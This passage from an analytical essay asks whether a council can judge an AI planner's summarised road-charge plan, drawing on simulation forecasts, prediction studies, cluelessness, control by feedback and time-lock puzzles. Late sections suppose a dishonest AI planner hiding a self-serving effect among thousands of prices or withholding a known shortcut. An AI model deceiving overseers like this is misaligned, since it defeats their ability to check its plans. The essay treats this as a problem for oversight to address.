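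Even these wide ranges did not match the recorded deaths well in either scenario, because the simulated epidemic started too slowly. Edeling and colleagues varied the 19 inputs but held the reproduction number fixed within each scenario. As with the seasonal storm forecasts that were too narrow, the ranges reflected only the uncertainty that the forecasters chose to include.

Three inputs accounted for about half of the variation in deaths in the first scenario and two-thirds in the second. They were the time before an infected person becomes infectious, how much social distancing reduces contact, and the delay before sick people isolate. The last two describe how people respond to the policy. In general, inputs about the measures and people's behaviour mattered more than inputs about geography.

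Other epidemic models had the same trouble. In the summer of 2020, Cornell University modelled whether it could safely reopen. According to *Modeling for COVID-19 college reopening decisions*, the model could have produced the actual course of the next academic year, but nobody had yet measured several key inputs accurately for students, so the modellers had to try 2,000 combinations of plausible values. *When the Best Pandemic Models are the Simplest* argues that extra complexity makes a model little more useful for setting policy. In its example, three reasonable versions of a detailed model differed more from each other than their average did from a simple model.

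### Britain's output in spring 2020

On 21 May 2020 a group of economists released a forecast that Britain's output in the second quarter would be 21.5% lower than in the last quarter of 2019. The first official estimate of the fall was 22.1%. The median forecast from other institutions that May was 16.6%, and the Bank of England's was 30%. *In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021) describes the model behind the forecast and examines why it was so accurate.

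The model has 55 industries with one firm each, and a single household in place of individual people. Each day, industries order materials, produce what their workers and stocks allow, and ration their output if there isn't enough. It was difficult to decide what should happen when a material runs short. Many models assume that an industry needs all of its inputs in fixed proportions. Steel companies buy restaurant meals, presumably for canteens and clients, so in such a model closing the restaurants would stop most steel production. Pichler and colleagues asked industry analysts which inputs each industry could not do without for two months, and let production continue without the others.

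The forecast depended on estimates of how much the lockdown would restrict each industry and reduce demand. It also partly covered a period that had already passed, since more than half of the quarter was over by 21 May. But the official figure did not exist yet, so the modellers could not have adjusted the model to match it.

The forecasts for individual industries were much less accurate than the forecast for the total, with an average error of 14 percentage points. The total was within one point, so the industry errors must have largely cancelled out or fallen mostly on small industries. In the revised version, which Pichler and colleagues chose with hindsight, the average error was still about 12 points, and the model did badly on car manufacturing and air transport.

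Several combinations of assumptions gave good results for the total. Severe restrictions with some flexibility in production worked about as well as milder restrictions with less flexibility. Severe restrictions with rigid production made almost the whole simulated economy collapse. A good result for the total therefore doesn't show which combination is true, and the combinations may predict different effects from a new policy, such as reopening one industry early.

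Some inputs were wrong. The demand estimates came from a 2006 study by the US Congressional Budget Office of how a pandemic might change spending. The office expected people to spend more on health care, but they spent less.

### Computation, inputs and behaviour

The errors in these cases came mainly from inputs that nobody had measured, such as the reproduction number or next year's exports, and from assumptions about behaviour, such as how much people would keep their distance. Irreducibility did not directly cause them. A model with no shortcut has to be run step by step, and the modellers did this, running the Austrian model 500 times from each starting quarter and the Imperial model thousands of times. A faster computer would not have corrected the errors.

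The Imperial model's total deaths were fairly easy to predict from its inputs. The inputs' separate effects, ignoring interactions, explained nearly 80% of the variation in one scenario and about 90% in the other. Edeling and colleagues used this kind of regularity to approximate the program's output with polynomials, which are much faster to calculate than an epidemic with millions of people. They also suggest building faster substitutes for the model. The death toll had a fairly good approximate shortcut, though no one has shown that the model's full history has one.

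The amount of computing a simulation needs can still do harm indirectly, because learning which inputs matter takes many runs. Trying only two values for each of 19 inputs, in every combination, takes 524,288 runs. Edeling and colleagues used only 3,000 per scenario because their method concentrated on the inputs that affected the results, and they say they could not have applied it to all 940 inputs. If the epidemic had a simple exact formula, searching through the inputs would take much less computing. Irreducibility can therefore leave a wrong input undiscovered for longer, even when it doesn't make any single forecast wrong.

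None of these models was the full simulation that the road-charge argument needs. Even in the model with one agent per person, the simulated Austrians have no friends, moods or grudges. A defender of the argument could say that the models failed for this reason and that an exact simulation would have succeeded. It might have, but it would need an enormous computer and exact data on every person. The record also gives little evidence that adding more of the available kind of detail improves forecasts of totals such as national output. A model with one firm in each of 55 industries forecast Britain's output closely, and a forecast of Austria's output from two numbers was as accurate as one from nine million agents.

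The predictions that held up were mostly broad ones: the size of the fall in British output, the overall effects of the Stockholm charge, and the warning that an unchecked epidemic would kill hundreds of thousands. Breakdowns by industry, town and time of day were much less accurate. The council could therefore give some credence to a planner's forecast of total traffic under a simple charge, but much less to a forecast for one bus route at night.

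### Language models as simulated people

If assumptions about behaviour are a weak point, modellers could stop writing the rules by hand. Some newer simulations instead give a language model a description of each agent, such as a night-shift cleaner with two children and no car, and the situation that agent faces. The model's output determines the agent's next action, which changes the situation for the other agents.

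Language models could help with the Lucas critique. A fixed rule covers only the responses its author thought of, while a language model can produce others, such as the cleaner swapping shifts with a colleague or sharing a taxi when the bus is full. But a plausible story about one cleaner is not evidence of whether real cleaners would do these things, or how many would.

Past policies are a poor test of agents based on a language model, because the model's training data may include their outcomes. A clean test needs a policy that took effect after the training data ended, or predictions recorded beforehand.

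Another problem is that much of the training data on people's behaviour comes from their own accounts, which can be inaccurate. Stockholm's drivers considerably understated how much they had changed their behaviour, and agents that learned from such accounts might do the same. The agents might also be too much alike, since one language model simulates them all, so the simulation might not show when a plan hurts the 1% of residents whose circumstances are unusual.

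The modeller can also adjust the wording of each description. If the modeller rewrites the descriptions until the simulated city matches last year's traffic, the simulation has been fitted to that data, and a different set of descriptions might fit just as well but give a different forecast for the charges. If the council tries the charges in one district first, it could ask the planner to record its predictions beforehand, and then check whether the simulation predicted the results more accurately than a simple formula.

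## Whether the outcomes people care about depend on detail

Simulations have forecast national totals far better than the fate of one industry, town or bus route. Whether that is good enough for a council depends on the third premise of the road-charge argument, that the reviewer needs what a short description loses. If the council cares mainly about totals, it loses little by reading a two-page summary.

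Many of the outcomes people want from a government are totals or averages. Ministers set targets for road deaths, household incomes, hospital waiting times and global temperature. An insurer can set a fair premium for a million houses without knowing which of them will burn down.

### Independent and shared risks

The number of people a plan will harm can be predictable even when nobody can predict who they will be. Suppose a plan exposes each of a million people to an independent 1% risk of serious harm. About 10,000 people will be harmed. The standard deviation is the square root of 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 100, so the number will almost certainly fall between 9,700 and 10,300.

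Now suppose the whole city drinks from one reservoir, which has a 1% chance of contamination. The expected number of people harmed is still 10,000, but the first plan will certainly hurt thousands of people, while this one has a 99% chance of hurting nobody and a 1% chance of hurting everyone.

Most real risks fall somewhere in between:

| How people share the risk | Expected number harmed | Typical deviation | Chance that nobody is harmed |
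|---|---|---|---|
| Each person separately | 10,000 | 100 | Practically zero |
| In groups of 1,000 with one fate per group | 10,000 | 3,100 | About 1 in 23,000 |
| All together | 10,000 | 99,500 | 99% |

Even weak links have a large effect. If any two people's outcomes have a correlation of only 0.001, too small for an ordinary survey to detect, the typical deviation is again about 3,100.

A summary can report a shared risk in one extra line, so shared risk doesn't rule out short summaries. Finding out whether people share the risk is harder, because that may depend on a detail nobody thought important, such as whether the signs on all 4,000 stretches of road run the same software. Even fifty years without a disaster wouldn't settle the question, because a shared disaster with a 1% chance each year has about a 60% chance of not happening in that time.

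### Natural abstraction

Some AI researchers suspect that people have good reason to think in totals and averages. In 2021 John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, set out the *natural abstraction hypothesis* on the forum LessWrong. Under this hypothesis, most details of any part of the world make no difference far away, so a few numbers capture all the information that reaches distant places. For example, someone waiting for a delayed bus in the next town may be able to infer that there is a long traffic queue in the city, but not what any driver in it was listening to. The hypothesis also includes the predictions that everyday human concepts mostly match those numbers and that other learning systems, including AI, will arrive at similar concepts.

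If the hypothesis is right, premise 3 is weaker. The planner and the council would share a vocabulary, and most details missing from the two pages would have little effect beyond their immediate surroundings.

Wentworth tested the first claim on simulated networks in which each variable depended linearly on a few neighbours, plus random noise. He reported that a short list of numbers captured nearly all the information that one region held about distant ones. Linear relationships are among the easiest to summarize, however. He also proved the Telephone Theorem, which states that when information passes along a chain, only what each link passes on perfectly survives in the limit. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed this work in 2023 and judged that the theorems fell well short of the hypothesis and that there had been few experiments.

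The evidence on whether AI systems arrive at similar concepts is indirect. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) compares how different neural networks represent the same pictures and captions. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the best match scored only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the paper leaves open whether that is a lot or a little.

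Even a proof of the hypothesis would cover only what matters far away, and people also care a great deal about what is near them. A cleaner may lose her job over a missed bus that leaves no trace in the next town's statistics.

### Outcomes that turn on one detail

In the 2000 US presidential election, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. If each of those voters had chosen by tossing a coin, the margin would have exceeded 537 votes more than four times in five. A forecast of each candidate's share to within half a percentage point would have been excellent, but it would not have identified the winner. A candidate's share is an average, so individual votes barely change it, but only one person can become president, so the electoral rules turned a tiny difference in votes into a huge difference in outcome.

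A software fault can have a similar effect when many machines share it. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. The computers crashed because one part of the program tried to read 21 values when another part had supplied only 20. A two-page summary of a plan to protect computers would leave out a detail like that.

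In an epidemic, a detail can decide the outcome early on and stop mattering later. Suppose that nine out of ten infected people infect nobody and the tenth infects 24 others, for an average of 2.4. A single infected traveller then starts a lasting epidemic only about 9% of the time, and whether it happens depends on who the traveller is and whom they meet. If fifty infected travellers arrive independently, at least one of them starts a lasting epidemic about 99% of the time, so a health minister can expect an epidemic without knowing details about any of them.

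### The Music Lab experiment

An election or an outbreak happens only once, so nobody can see how else it might have gone. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, the sociologists Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) got around this by running the same small market several times. Visitors to their website, Music Lab, could listen to 48 songs, rate them and download the ones they liked. The bands were so obscure that neither a student radio DJ nor the music editor of a teenage website had heard of any of them.

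The study had 14,341 participants, mostly young Americans, in two successive experiments of about 7,000 each. In each experiment, the site randomly assigned about 1,400 people to an independent group that saw only the names of the bands and songs. It randomly assigned the rest to eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they also saw how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. The first experiment showed the songs in random positions on a grid, and the second showed them in a list with the most downloaded songs in each world at the top.

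The researchers used a song's popularity in the independent group as a measure of its quality. They compared each song's share of downloads between every pair of worlds. In the first experiment, a world had only about 830 downloads spread over 48 songs, so some differences would have arisen by chance even without social influence. To allow for this, they split the independent group into two random halves 1,000 times and measured how much the halves differed.

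The worlds differed from each other more than the halves did, and the difference was larger in the second experiment, where popularity was easier to see. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports similar results from repeating the second design with 2,930 people of different backgrounds and tastes.

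Salganik and colleagues conclude that learning more about the songs or the participants could not remove this unpredictability. That is true of knowledge about the groups, which were statistically indistinguishable. But the worlds contained different individuals, and someone who knew each person's tastes and the order in which they arrived might have predicted the outcomes better. The experiment was also artificial, since visitors could take part only once and couldn't discuss the songs. The researchers expect social influence to be much stronger in real markets, where advertising and reviews also play a part.

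In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, and this part of the result was easy to predict. A regulator deciding whether websites should display download counts needs to know how the counts affect the market as a whole, which can be summarized in one sentence. But a record company deciding which band to sign needs to know which song will win, and no summary could have provided that. The council may need both kinds of information. If drivers choose their detours partly by following other drivers, the council may be able to foresee that traffic will pile up on a few side streets, but not which ones.

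### Predicting single lives

The Music Lab visitors influenced each other, but individual lives are hard to predict even when researchers treat each one separately. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict what had happened to American families by the time a child was fifteen (Salganik, Lundberg et al., 2020, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*). The teams had 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, collected by interviewers from the child's birth to age nine. The six outcomes were the child's school grades and perseverance, the family's material hardship and eviction, and whether the child's main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training.

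The organisers gave the teams the outcomes for half the families and kept the rest for testing. They scored each set of predictions with

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average every time).

A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and guessing the average for every family scores 0. The best score was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error was about 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average, and 0.05 means it was less than 3% smaller. A simple formula using four variables did almost as well: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and education at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

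The teams' predictions were closer to each other than to the truth. For eviction, job loss and job training, the errors were large for the families who experienced the event, and these are the families a social worker would want to find. The data left out genetic and geographic information to protect privacy, and the result covers only one study and six outcomes. But *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024) uses interviews with 40 of the families to explain the unpredictability, and its explanation suggests that similar difficulties will arise in many other cases, even with large datasets and complex algorithms.

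In a newer contest with far more data, 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026, *Births are difficult to predict*). Some teams used government registers covering everyone in that age range, about six million people. The best of their models identified 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of the people it predicted would have a child did. Training a model on more than about 100,000 people improved its predictions little. The researchers also simulated the luck involved in conception and pregnancy and found that luck alone would keep even an ideal model from being perfect, though the real models fell well short of that limit.

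The smaller survey gave better predictions, which identified 66% of the births and were right in 91% of the cases where they predicted one. Much of this accuracy came from one question, which asked whether and when people intended to have a child. A formula that used only that answer did better than most of the models that teams submitted for the survey. A council that wants to know whether night-shift cleaners can still get to work might therefore learn more by asking them than by buying more data about them, although Stockholm's drivers show that people can misjudge their own behaviour.

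These results weaken premise 3 in one respect. If nobody can predict which residents will lose their jobs, a summary of any length would have to leave out their names, so the omission isn't caused by the two-page limit. For the premise to hold, there must be details that matter to the council and that the planner has.

### Who is harmed

Totals can't capture some moral concerns. If a city demolishes one family's house without a hearing, it wrongs that family, however many other people gain. A reader told only that the plan costs the average resident two dollars wouldn't learn about the demolition.

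People usually state rights as short general rules. "Nobody will lose a home without a hearing and full compensation" is an example, and listing every resident's address would add nothing to it. But a single violation makes the rule false, even though it would barely change an average. The council therefore needs a distortion measure for rights that counts every violation, and it has to specify that measure before the planner writes the summary.

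Fairness is harder to summarize. Suppose one plan takes an hour a day from 10,000 residents, a different 10,000 each week. In a city of a million, each person is affected for about one week every two years. Another plan takes an hour a day from the same 10,000 residents all year. The total time lost is the same, but the second plan is much worse for the people it affects, and most people would call it less fair. The summary could include another line showing how concentrated the losses are.

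The council would also want to know whether the people who lose out have something in common. Breaking the results down by income, district or disability adds only a line or two each. But twenty yes-or-no characteristics, such as having a car, working nights or caring for a parent, can combine in more than a million ways, or about one for each resident. So no short summary can show that a plan is fair to every possible group. The council has to choose which groups to check, and a plan can pass all those checks even if it leaves the cleaners worse off.

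The people who lose out will often know it, so the council could set aside money for them to claim afterwards, without needing their names before the vote. This works for lost time and money, but not for people who die or who never connect their trouble with the plan, such as a shopkeeper who doesn't know why his customers stopped coming.

### Who is born

Another objection is that small details decide who will exist. Which child a couple has depends on which sperm reaches the egg, so a small change in the timing of conception will almost always produce a different child. Road charges would change when thousands of people get home in the evening. Within a few years, many of the city's newborns would be people who would not have been born without the charges, and they would affect the people they met.

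James Lenman's *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) uses this fact to argue against consequentialism, the view that only an act's consequences determine whether it is right. Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim, and she turns out to be a distant ancestor of Hitler. He argues that if all consequences count, the ones people can foresee are a tiny part of the total, so nobody has any idea which acts are right.

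If this supports premise 3, it does so for every decision. The council would also affect who is born by rejecting the charges or by changing the time of its meeting. So Lenman's argument gives the council no special reason to distrust a planner's complicated plan.

Some philosophers reply that the effects of an act fade like ripples in a pond, but Lenman answers that a change in who is born doesn't fade, because those people have descendants. A better reply is that unforeseeable effects cancel out on average, because for every story in which approving the charges leads to the birth of a tyrant, there is an equally likely story in which rejecting them does. Lenman doubts that ignorance entitles anyone to treat the two stories as equally likely. He adds that even if it does, the foreseeable effects would be a very weak reason to act, as weak as sparing a dog a broken leg would be as a reason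 to choose one plan for the Normandy landings over another. The economist Tyler Cowen replied in 2006 that the reason isn't weak when the foreseeable benefits are large, as when someone can stop a nuclear bomb from going off in a city.

Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), accepts that hidden effects cancel out in what she calls *simple* cases, where nobody has reason to expect them to go one way more than the other. She thinks there is a real problem in *complex* cases, where people have specific reasons to expect large long-run effects in both directions and no good way to weigh them. Saving children's lives, for example, may change the size of a population, which could be good or bad for later generations. Road charges could also be a complex case. A quieter centre might attract new residents, and a larger city might have higher incomes but strain its water supply.

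The council has a reason to want more detail only in complex cases, because in simple cases more detail would just replace one unknown future with another. A longer summary could list the mechanisms that could make the outcome better or worse, but it couldn't add up their effects over two centuries, and Greaves offers no formula for doing so. Lenman concludes that people should give up consequentialism and hold agents responsible for the effects they could reasonably have foreseen. On that view, the council has done its duty if it takes proper care to learn what those effects are.

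### Averaging, amplifying and undoing

A reviewer can decide how far to rely on a summary by asking, for each outcome in it, whether the system averages out small differences or amplifies them, and whether anyone can undo the outcome if it is bad.

Small differences fade when each change causes, on average, well under one further change, and they spread when it causes more than one. If each driver who moves to a side street leads an average of half a driver to follow, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or two drivers. If each leads 0.9 others, the total is ten. If each leads 1.1 others, the total reaches 64 after twenty rounds and keeps growing. The average can also change with conditions, as when an extra bus passenger displaces someone else only if the bus is full.

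Sornette and Osorio describe systems as varied as earthquakes, financial markets and epileptic seizures with two broad measures, how much the parts differ and how strongly they influence each other. They argue that some of the largest events come from feedback that is active only for a while, so a system may average out differences for years before it starts to amplify them. Years of quiet traffic are therefore weak evidence about how traffic will behave in a year with road charges.

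Within the same system, small differences can average out for one outcome and grow for another. In the Imperial College epidemic model, chance had little effect on total deaths but a large effect on when a given town had its outbreak. The council can ask the planner to rerun its city model with different random numbers and mark the lines of the summary that barely change. Chance matters least for those lines, though an assumption shared by every run could still make them wrong.

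A range of outcomes isn't always enough to summarize how a system that amplifies small differences will behave. Heninger and Johnson point out in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* that some chaotic systems can settle into one of several different patterns depending on how they start, and that in others even the long-run statistics change unpredictably. For example, if a town centre might either thrive or empty out, averaging the two outcomes would not describe either of them.

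Being able to undo an outcome can be worth more than a better forecast. Suppose a plan has an 80% chance of gaining 100 million dollars and a 20% chance of losing 300 million. On average it gains 20 million. If the council can notice the failure and stop after losing 30 million, the average gain rises to 74 million without a more accurate forecast. The council can cancel the charges overnight, but that won't undo their effects on people who have already sold their cars or moved house.

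| | The council can undo it | The council can't undo it |
|---|---|---|
| **Small differences average out** | Total traffic under a simple charge. Two pages are enough. | Deaths from pollution on the diverted routes. The total fits on one line, but the council should ask for a range and for the groups most at risk. |
| **Small differences grow** | Crowding on particular side streets. The council can try the charges in one district and watch. | Closing the only depot that could restart the old bus network. The council shouldn't rely on a summary, and should ask for a plan that keeps the depot. |

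A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post compares this to pinball. An expert player can't predict the ball's path for long either, but keeps the ball where the flippers can still control it. The council could likewise start with low charges and be ready to restore the old bus timetable.

How much time there is to undo an outcome also matters. The cleaners' bus is in the amplifying row as soon as it is full, and the council can fix that by adding a second bus. But a cleaner who arrives late every night may lose her job within weeks, and adding a bus after the annual review won't get her job back. So the council needs weekly passenger counts for that route from the first night of the charges.

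## Whether the planner is as limited as its reviewer

The council would learn things from weekly passenger counts that the planner may not know either. The fourth premise of the road-charge argument is that the planner is in a better position than the reviewer to know a plan's effects. This is in tension with the first premise, that nobody can find the city's future by a shortcut, even though the fourth premise sounds obvious when the planner is a powerful AI system.

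### The symmetry argument

If there is no shortcut to predicting the city's future, the planner must have made its forecast either by running the full simulation or by using a simpler model that leaves out most of the city.

The simpler model is far more likely. The planner then knows only what its model implies and roughly how far to trust it, and it may be able to explain both. It could tell the council, "I assume drivers compare five routes, value an hour at 12 dollars, and one in eight can change their working hours." A councillor reading this might notice that it doesn't mention full buses.

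So the two pages don't have to be faithful to the city to be as good as the planner's own knowledge. They only have to be faithful to the planner's model. In the notation of information theory, if the planner writes the summary from what it knows and nothing else, then

I(effects; summary) ≤ I(effects; planner's knowledge).

A crude model puts the planner and the council in much the same position, whatever the length of the summary.

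The weak point of the argument is the assumption that a model simpler than the city is simple enough to explain. The neural network that Wolfram trained on a cellular automaton had about 800,000 adjustable numbers. It is far simpler than a city, but printing its numbers would take more than a thousand pages. The planner could also have advantages that don't depend on a shortcut, such as a bigger computer.

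### Heninger and Johnson on the limits of intelligence

In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson question the common assumption that a superintelligence's abilities would be practically unbounded. They imagine a system whose intelligence and computing power are limited only by the laws of physics. Even this system could have little room to outdo people at a task, either because people already do it almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe, or because it is so hard that neither can do it well.

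Chaos makes some consequences hard to predict even for a planner with much better data. Measurements have limited precision, outside forces disturb the system, and Heisenberg's uncertainty principle guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow quickly, so better data extend a forecast only a little. If errors double every day, a planner with data a thousand times more precise than the council's can predict only about ten days further ahead.

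Heninger and Johnson also suggest that chaos in the brain makes some human behaviour inherently unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. This is more speculative. They say single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, but accept that nobody knows how far this carries over to a whole brain. If it does carry over, the planner couldn't reliably predict what one cleaner will do when her bus is full, though it might still predict what most cleaners will do.

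Their argument limits what the planner can know, but shows little about how the planner compares with the council. A commenter on their post objected that it conflates two claims, that a superintelligence wouldn't be omniscient and that it wouldn't be far ahead of people. He imagined an AI that could do the work of 10 trillion unusually smart people, each running at a hundred times human speed. It wouldn't be omniscient, but it would be very far ahead of people. Similarly, if the council falls well short of the best possible forecast, the planner could forecast much better than the council without coming near that limit.

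### Steering instead of predicting

Other commenters replied that intelligence is mainly for acting. The pinball player can't predict the ball for long but can keep it near the flippers. One commenter wrote that anyone with a trustworthy question-answering AI would ask it for plans that work without predicting unpredictable things, rather than for the predictions themselves.

A small calculation shows why this can succeed. Suppose traffic on a street drifts away from its target, and any deviation doubles every day. A deviation of 10 cars grows to 10,240 after ten days. But if a clerk measures the deviation every evening to within 10 cars and adjusts the charge to cancel what she measured, at most 10 cars of deviation remain, which grow to at most 20 by the next evening. She can therefore promise that the deviation won't exceed 20 cars on any of the next 10,000 days, even though she couldn't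 forecast the uncorrected traffic two weeks ahead.

She doesn't need much information either. If measurements are exact and nothing else disturbs the street, one bit a day is enough, because the range of possible deviations doubles each day and a reading of whether the deviation is in the upper or lower half of that range halves it again.

Feedback makes a system easier to summarize because the controller removes small differences before they can spread, so the details of the starting state stop mattering. "The room will stay between 19 and 21 degrees" is a good summary of a house with a thermostat in most weather, but the weather still affects the gas bill. Feedback moves much of the uncertainty from the outcome to the effort needed to produce it. If a rule adjusts road charges to keep traffic moving, people who have to drive at seven in the morning can't be sure what they will pay. The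 outcome also becomes uncertain when the controller reaches its limit, as a heater does on an exceptionally cold night, so a summary of the traffic rule should include the maximum charge and what happens if that isn't enough.

The commenters disagreed about how far an agent can control what it can't predict. One argued that chaotic systems are unusually easy to steer because small pushes grow. In the street example, a push of one millionth of a unit changes the traffic by about one unit twenty days later. Another answered that no agent can control a system beyond its ability to predict it. The street example fits both views. The clerk controls the traffic for decades, but only by repeatedly predicting one day ahead. To use the tiny push, she would have to know the traffic to within a millionth of a unit, and any driver who oversleeps changes it by more than that.

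A third commenter pointed out that other people steer too, and those who check more often can cancel a clever intervention with much less intelligence. For example, drivers with navigation apps might undo a planner's subtle adjustment within the hour. The commenter added that a controller that loses contact with a chaotic system also loses control of it. If an AI needed constant contact to keep influencing someone, a retreat in the countryside would be enough to end that influence.

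If a plan works by steering, the council would be giving the planner continuing authority over the charges. The council would need to know what target the planner is steering toward, how often it checks, and who can overrule it. Much of this is easier to judge than a ten-year forecast. Steering also weakens the fourth premise, because ordinary officials with traffic counters can do a lot of it without a planner that can predict further ahead than they can.

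All of this depends on being able to act again. If the clerk checks the street once a week instead of every evening, a deviation of 0.1 grows to 12.8 between checks. Suppose a bus company permanently drops its route along the street once the deviation passes 5, which happens on the sixth day. Daily checks would prevent this, but with weekly checks the clerk would find out too late. If the plan itself includes an irreversible step, such as selling the land under the depot, no later measurement helps, and the council has to rely on the forecast.

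In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) suggest training AI systems to check with the user before any important and irreversible action. A planner that did so would leave the council with a short list of steps to approve based only on a forecast. The list would be incomplete because some irreversible changes, such as a cleaner's dismissal, are effects of the plan rather than steps in it, and the council wouldn't be asked to approve them.

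### More computing power

The planner may be able to run a simulation that the council can't. Suppose one run of a detailed city model takes the planner a minute, and the planner runs it 10,000 times to see the range of outcomes. That takes a week. On a council computer a thousand times slower, the same work takes 19 years.

This is a real advantage, and irreducibility increases it, because the council has no shortcut to the same answer. But the advantage is in the amount of computation done, and the results may still fit on two pages. The council could also rent a larger computer. Someone who has carried out a long computation can even supply a proof of having done so that a much slower computer can check.

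More computing power also helps less than it seems to when the computation needed rises steeply with detail. In Rosas's gas example, adding ten molecules to the fully detailed calculation makes it take about a million times longer, so a planner with a million times more computing power could track only about ten more. Most planners would drop the detail instead, and then the symmetry argument applies again. Extra computing power also doesn't supply missing information, so a planner that doesn't know when the hospital's night shift ends will get the same wrong answer even if it repeats the calculation 10,000 times.

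### Concepts people lack

A model that is short in the planner's own terms can be long when put into terms anyone else uses. Shah and colleagues write that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, has an intuitive understanding of proteins far beyond any person's. They also give the example of someone trying to judge a move by AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go.

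Suppose the planner discovers a quantity Q, a weighted sum of 3,000 traffic readings, and finds that queues spread across the city within three weeks whenever Q rises above 1. This law can be stated in one line, but defining Q takes 3,000 weights, and perhaps nobody can say in words what it measures.

The council could still use Q. People used thermometers for about two centuries before anyone could explain temperature by the motion of molecules. If the council had seen Q's warnings prove correct for two years, it would have good reason to act on the next one. But it would depend on the planner to work out what would lower Q, and to recognise in advance a change in the city that would make Q useless.

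AI systems that forecast social and political events haven't posed this problem so far, at least on the surface. They use language models, and Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) notes that this lets them spell out the reasoning behind each forecast, which helps persuade decision-makers. But the explanation may not match the reasoning that produced the forecast. Shah and colleagues wrote that research on the inner workings of AI systems had not yet made it possible to test whether an AI's explanation matches its internal reasoning.

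### A thousand rejected plans

The council sees one plan, but the planner may have compared thousands. It may have found, for example, that a slightly higher charge on one bridge causes a jam on the next, which is why the plan keeps that charge low. A two-page description of the chosen plan leaves out the other plans and the reasons for rejecting them.

Comparing many plans also inflates the planner's forecast for the one it picks. Suppose it tests 1,000 sets of prices, each of which would really shorten journeys by 3 minutes. The model's error for each set is random, typically about 2 minutes in either direction. The set that looks best will be the one the model overestimates most. On average, the largest of 1,000 such errors is about 6.5 minutes, so the planner will report a saving of about 9.5 minutes when the real saving is 3. With a million sets, the reported saving rises to nearly 13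 minutes. The decision theorists James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

The example is extreme, because real plans differ in quality and a model's errors for similar plans tend to be similar. Still, an honest planner's forecast for the plan it recommends can become more misleading as it compares more plans. The council should ask how many plans the planner compared and request a new forecast of the winner from a different model, preferably one not used in the search.

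The search can also produce a better summary than the winning plan alone would allow. If 990 of the best 1,000 plans put a high charge on the same three bridges and differ randomly everywhere else, the planner can tell the council that those three charges matter and the rest hardly do. That may be the most useful information in the document, and the planner can learn it only by comparing many plans.

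### A private shortcut

The planner might also know a shortcut through the computation that nobody else knows. Cryptographers can build such cases on purpose. In 1996 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner described a *time-lock puzzle*, which locks a message so that nobody can read it until a computer has worked for a chosen length of time.

The solver has to start with a number and square it again and again, keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number. Take 2 as the start, 77 as the fixed number and ten squarings, which gives 2^(2^10) = 2^1024. The remainders are

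2 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16,

so the answer is 16. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a second computer doesn't help.

The person who made the puzzle knows that 77 = 7 × 11. Dividing 2^6 = 64 by 7 leaves 1, and dividing 2^10 = 1024 by 11 also leaves 1. Since 60 = (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) is a multiple of both 6 and 10, dividing 2^60 by 77 also leaves 1, so removing 60 factors of 2 from the product doesn't change the remainder. The exponent 1024 is 17 × 60 + 4, so the maker gets the answer, 2^4 = 16, without doing the ten squarings.

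Anyone can factor 77 or notice that the remainders above repeat every four steps, but neither shortcut is practical when the fixed number has about 600 digits. In 1999 Rivest published a puzzle of this kind with about 80 trillion squarings, which he expected to take 35 years. He had used the two primes to compute the answer beforehand. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved it in 2019 by doing the squarings one after another, which took about three and a half years of computing.

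The process looked irreducible to Fabrot, but Rivest could get the result with a short calculation. It isn't irreducible by the formal definition, because a fast program exists, though Fabrot didn't have it. So if a planner has a private shortcut, the first premise is false as it stands, because the planner can find the future without running every step. A defender of the argument could weaken the premise to say that no reviewer can find a shortcut, and it would then no longer conflict with the fourth premise.

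But then someone has to explain why the planner doesn't share its shortcut. Rivest's secret is two primes of about 300 digits each, which fit in a short paragraph. Anyone given them can check them by multiplying them together, then find the answer in well under a second. If the planner has found a regularity in the city's traffic comparable to the cancellation in rule 90, it can show the council. If it could explain the shortcut but refuses, the council's problem is the planner's honesty and has little to do with computational irreducibility. The argument holds only if the planner can't put the shortcut into human terms, and then the problem is that people lack the necessary concepts.

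Time-lock puzzles may also be a poor guide to cities. A puzzle's maker has a shortcut because they chose the primes first and built the public number from them, and nobody built the city that way. But the planner does design the plan. A dishonest planner could look for a set of prices with an effect that it understood and others would be slow to discover, such as sending shoppers past one landlord's properties. Having 384,000 prices to set would make such an effect easier to hide, so the council could reduce the risk by insisting on fewer prices.

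### Harms the planner does not foresee

Shah and colleagues sort the harms an AI system might cause partly by what the system knew. They call it misalignment if the system knowingly caused harm against its developer's intentions, and a mistake if it didn't know its output would lead to harm.

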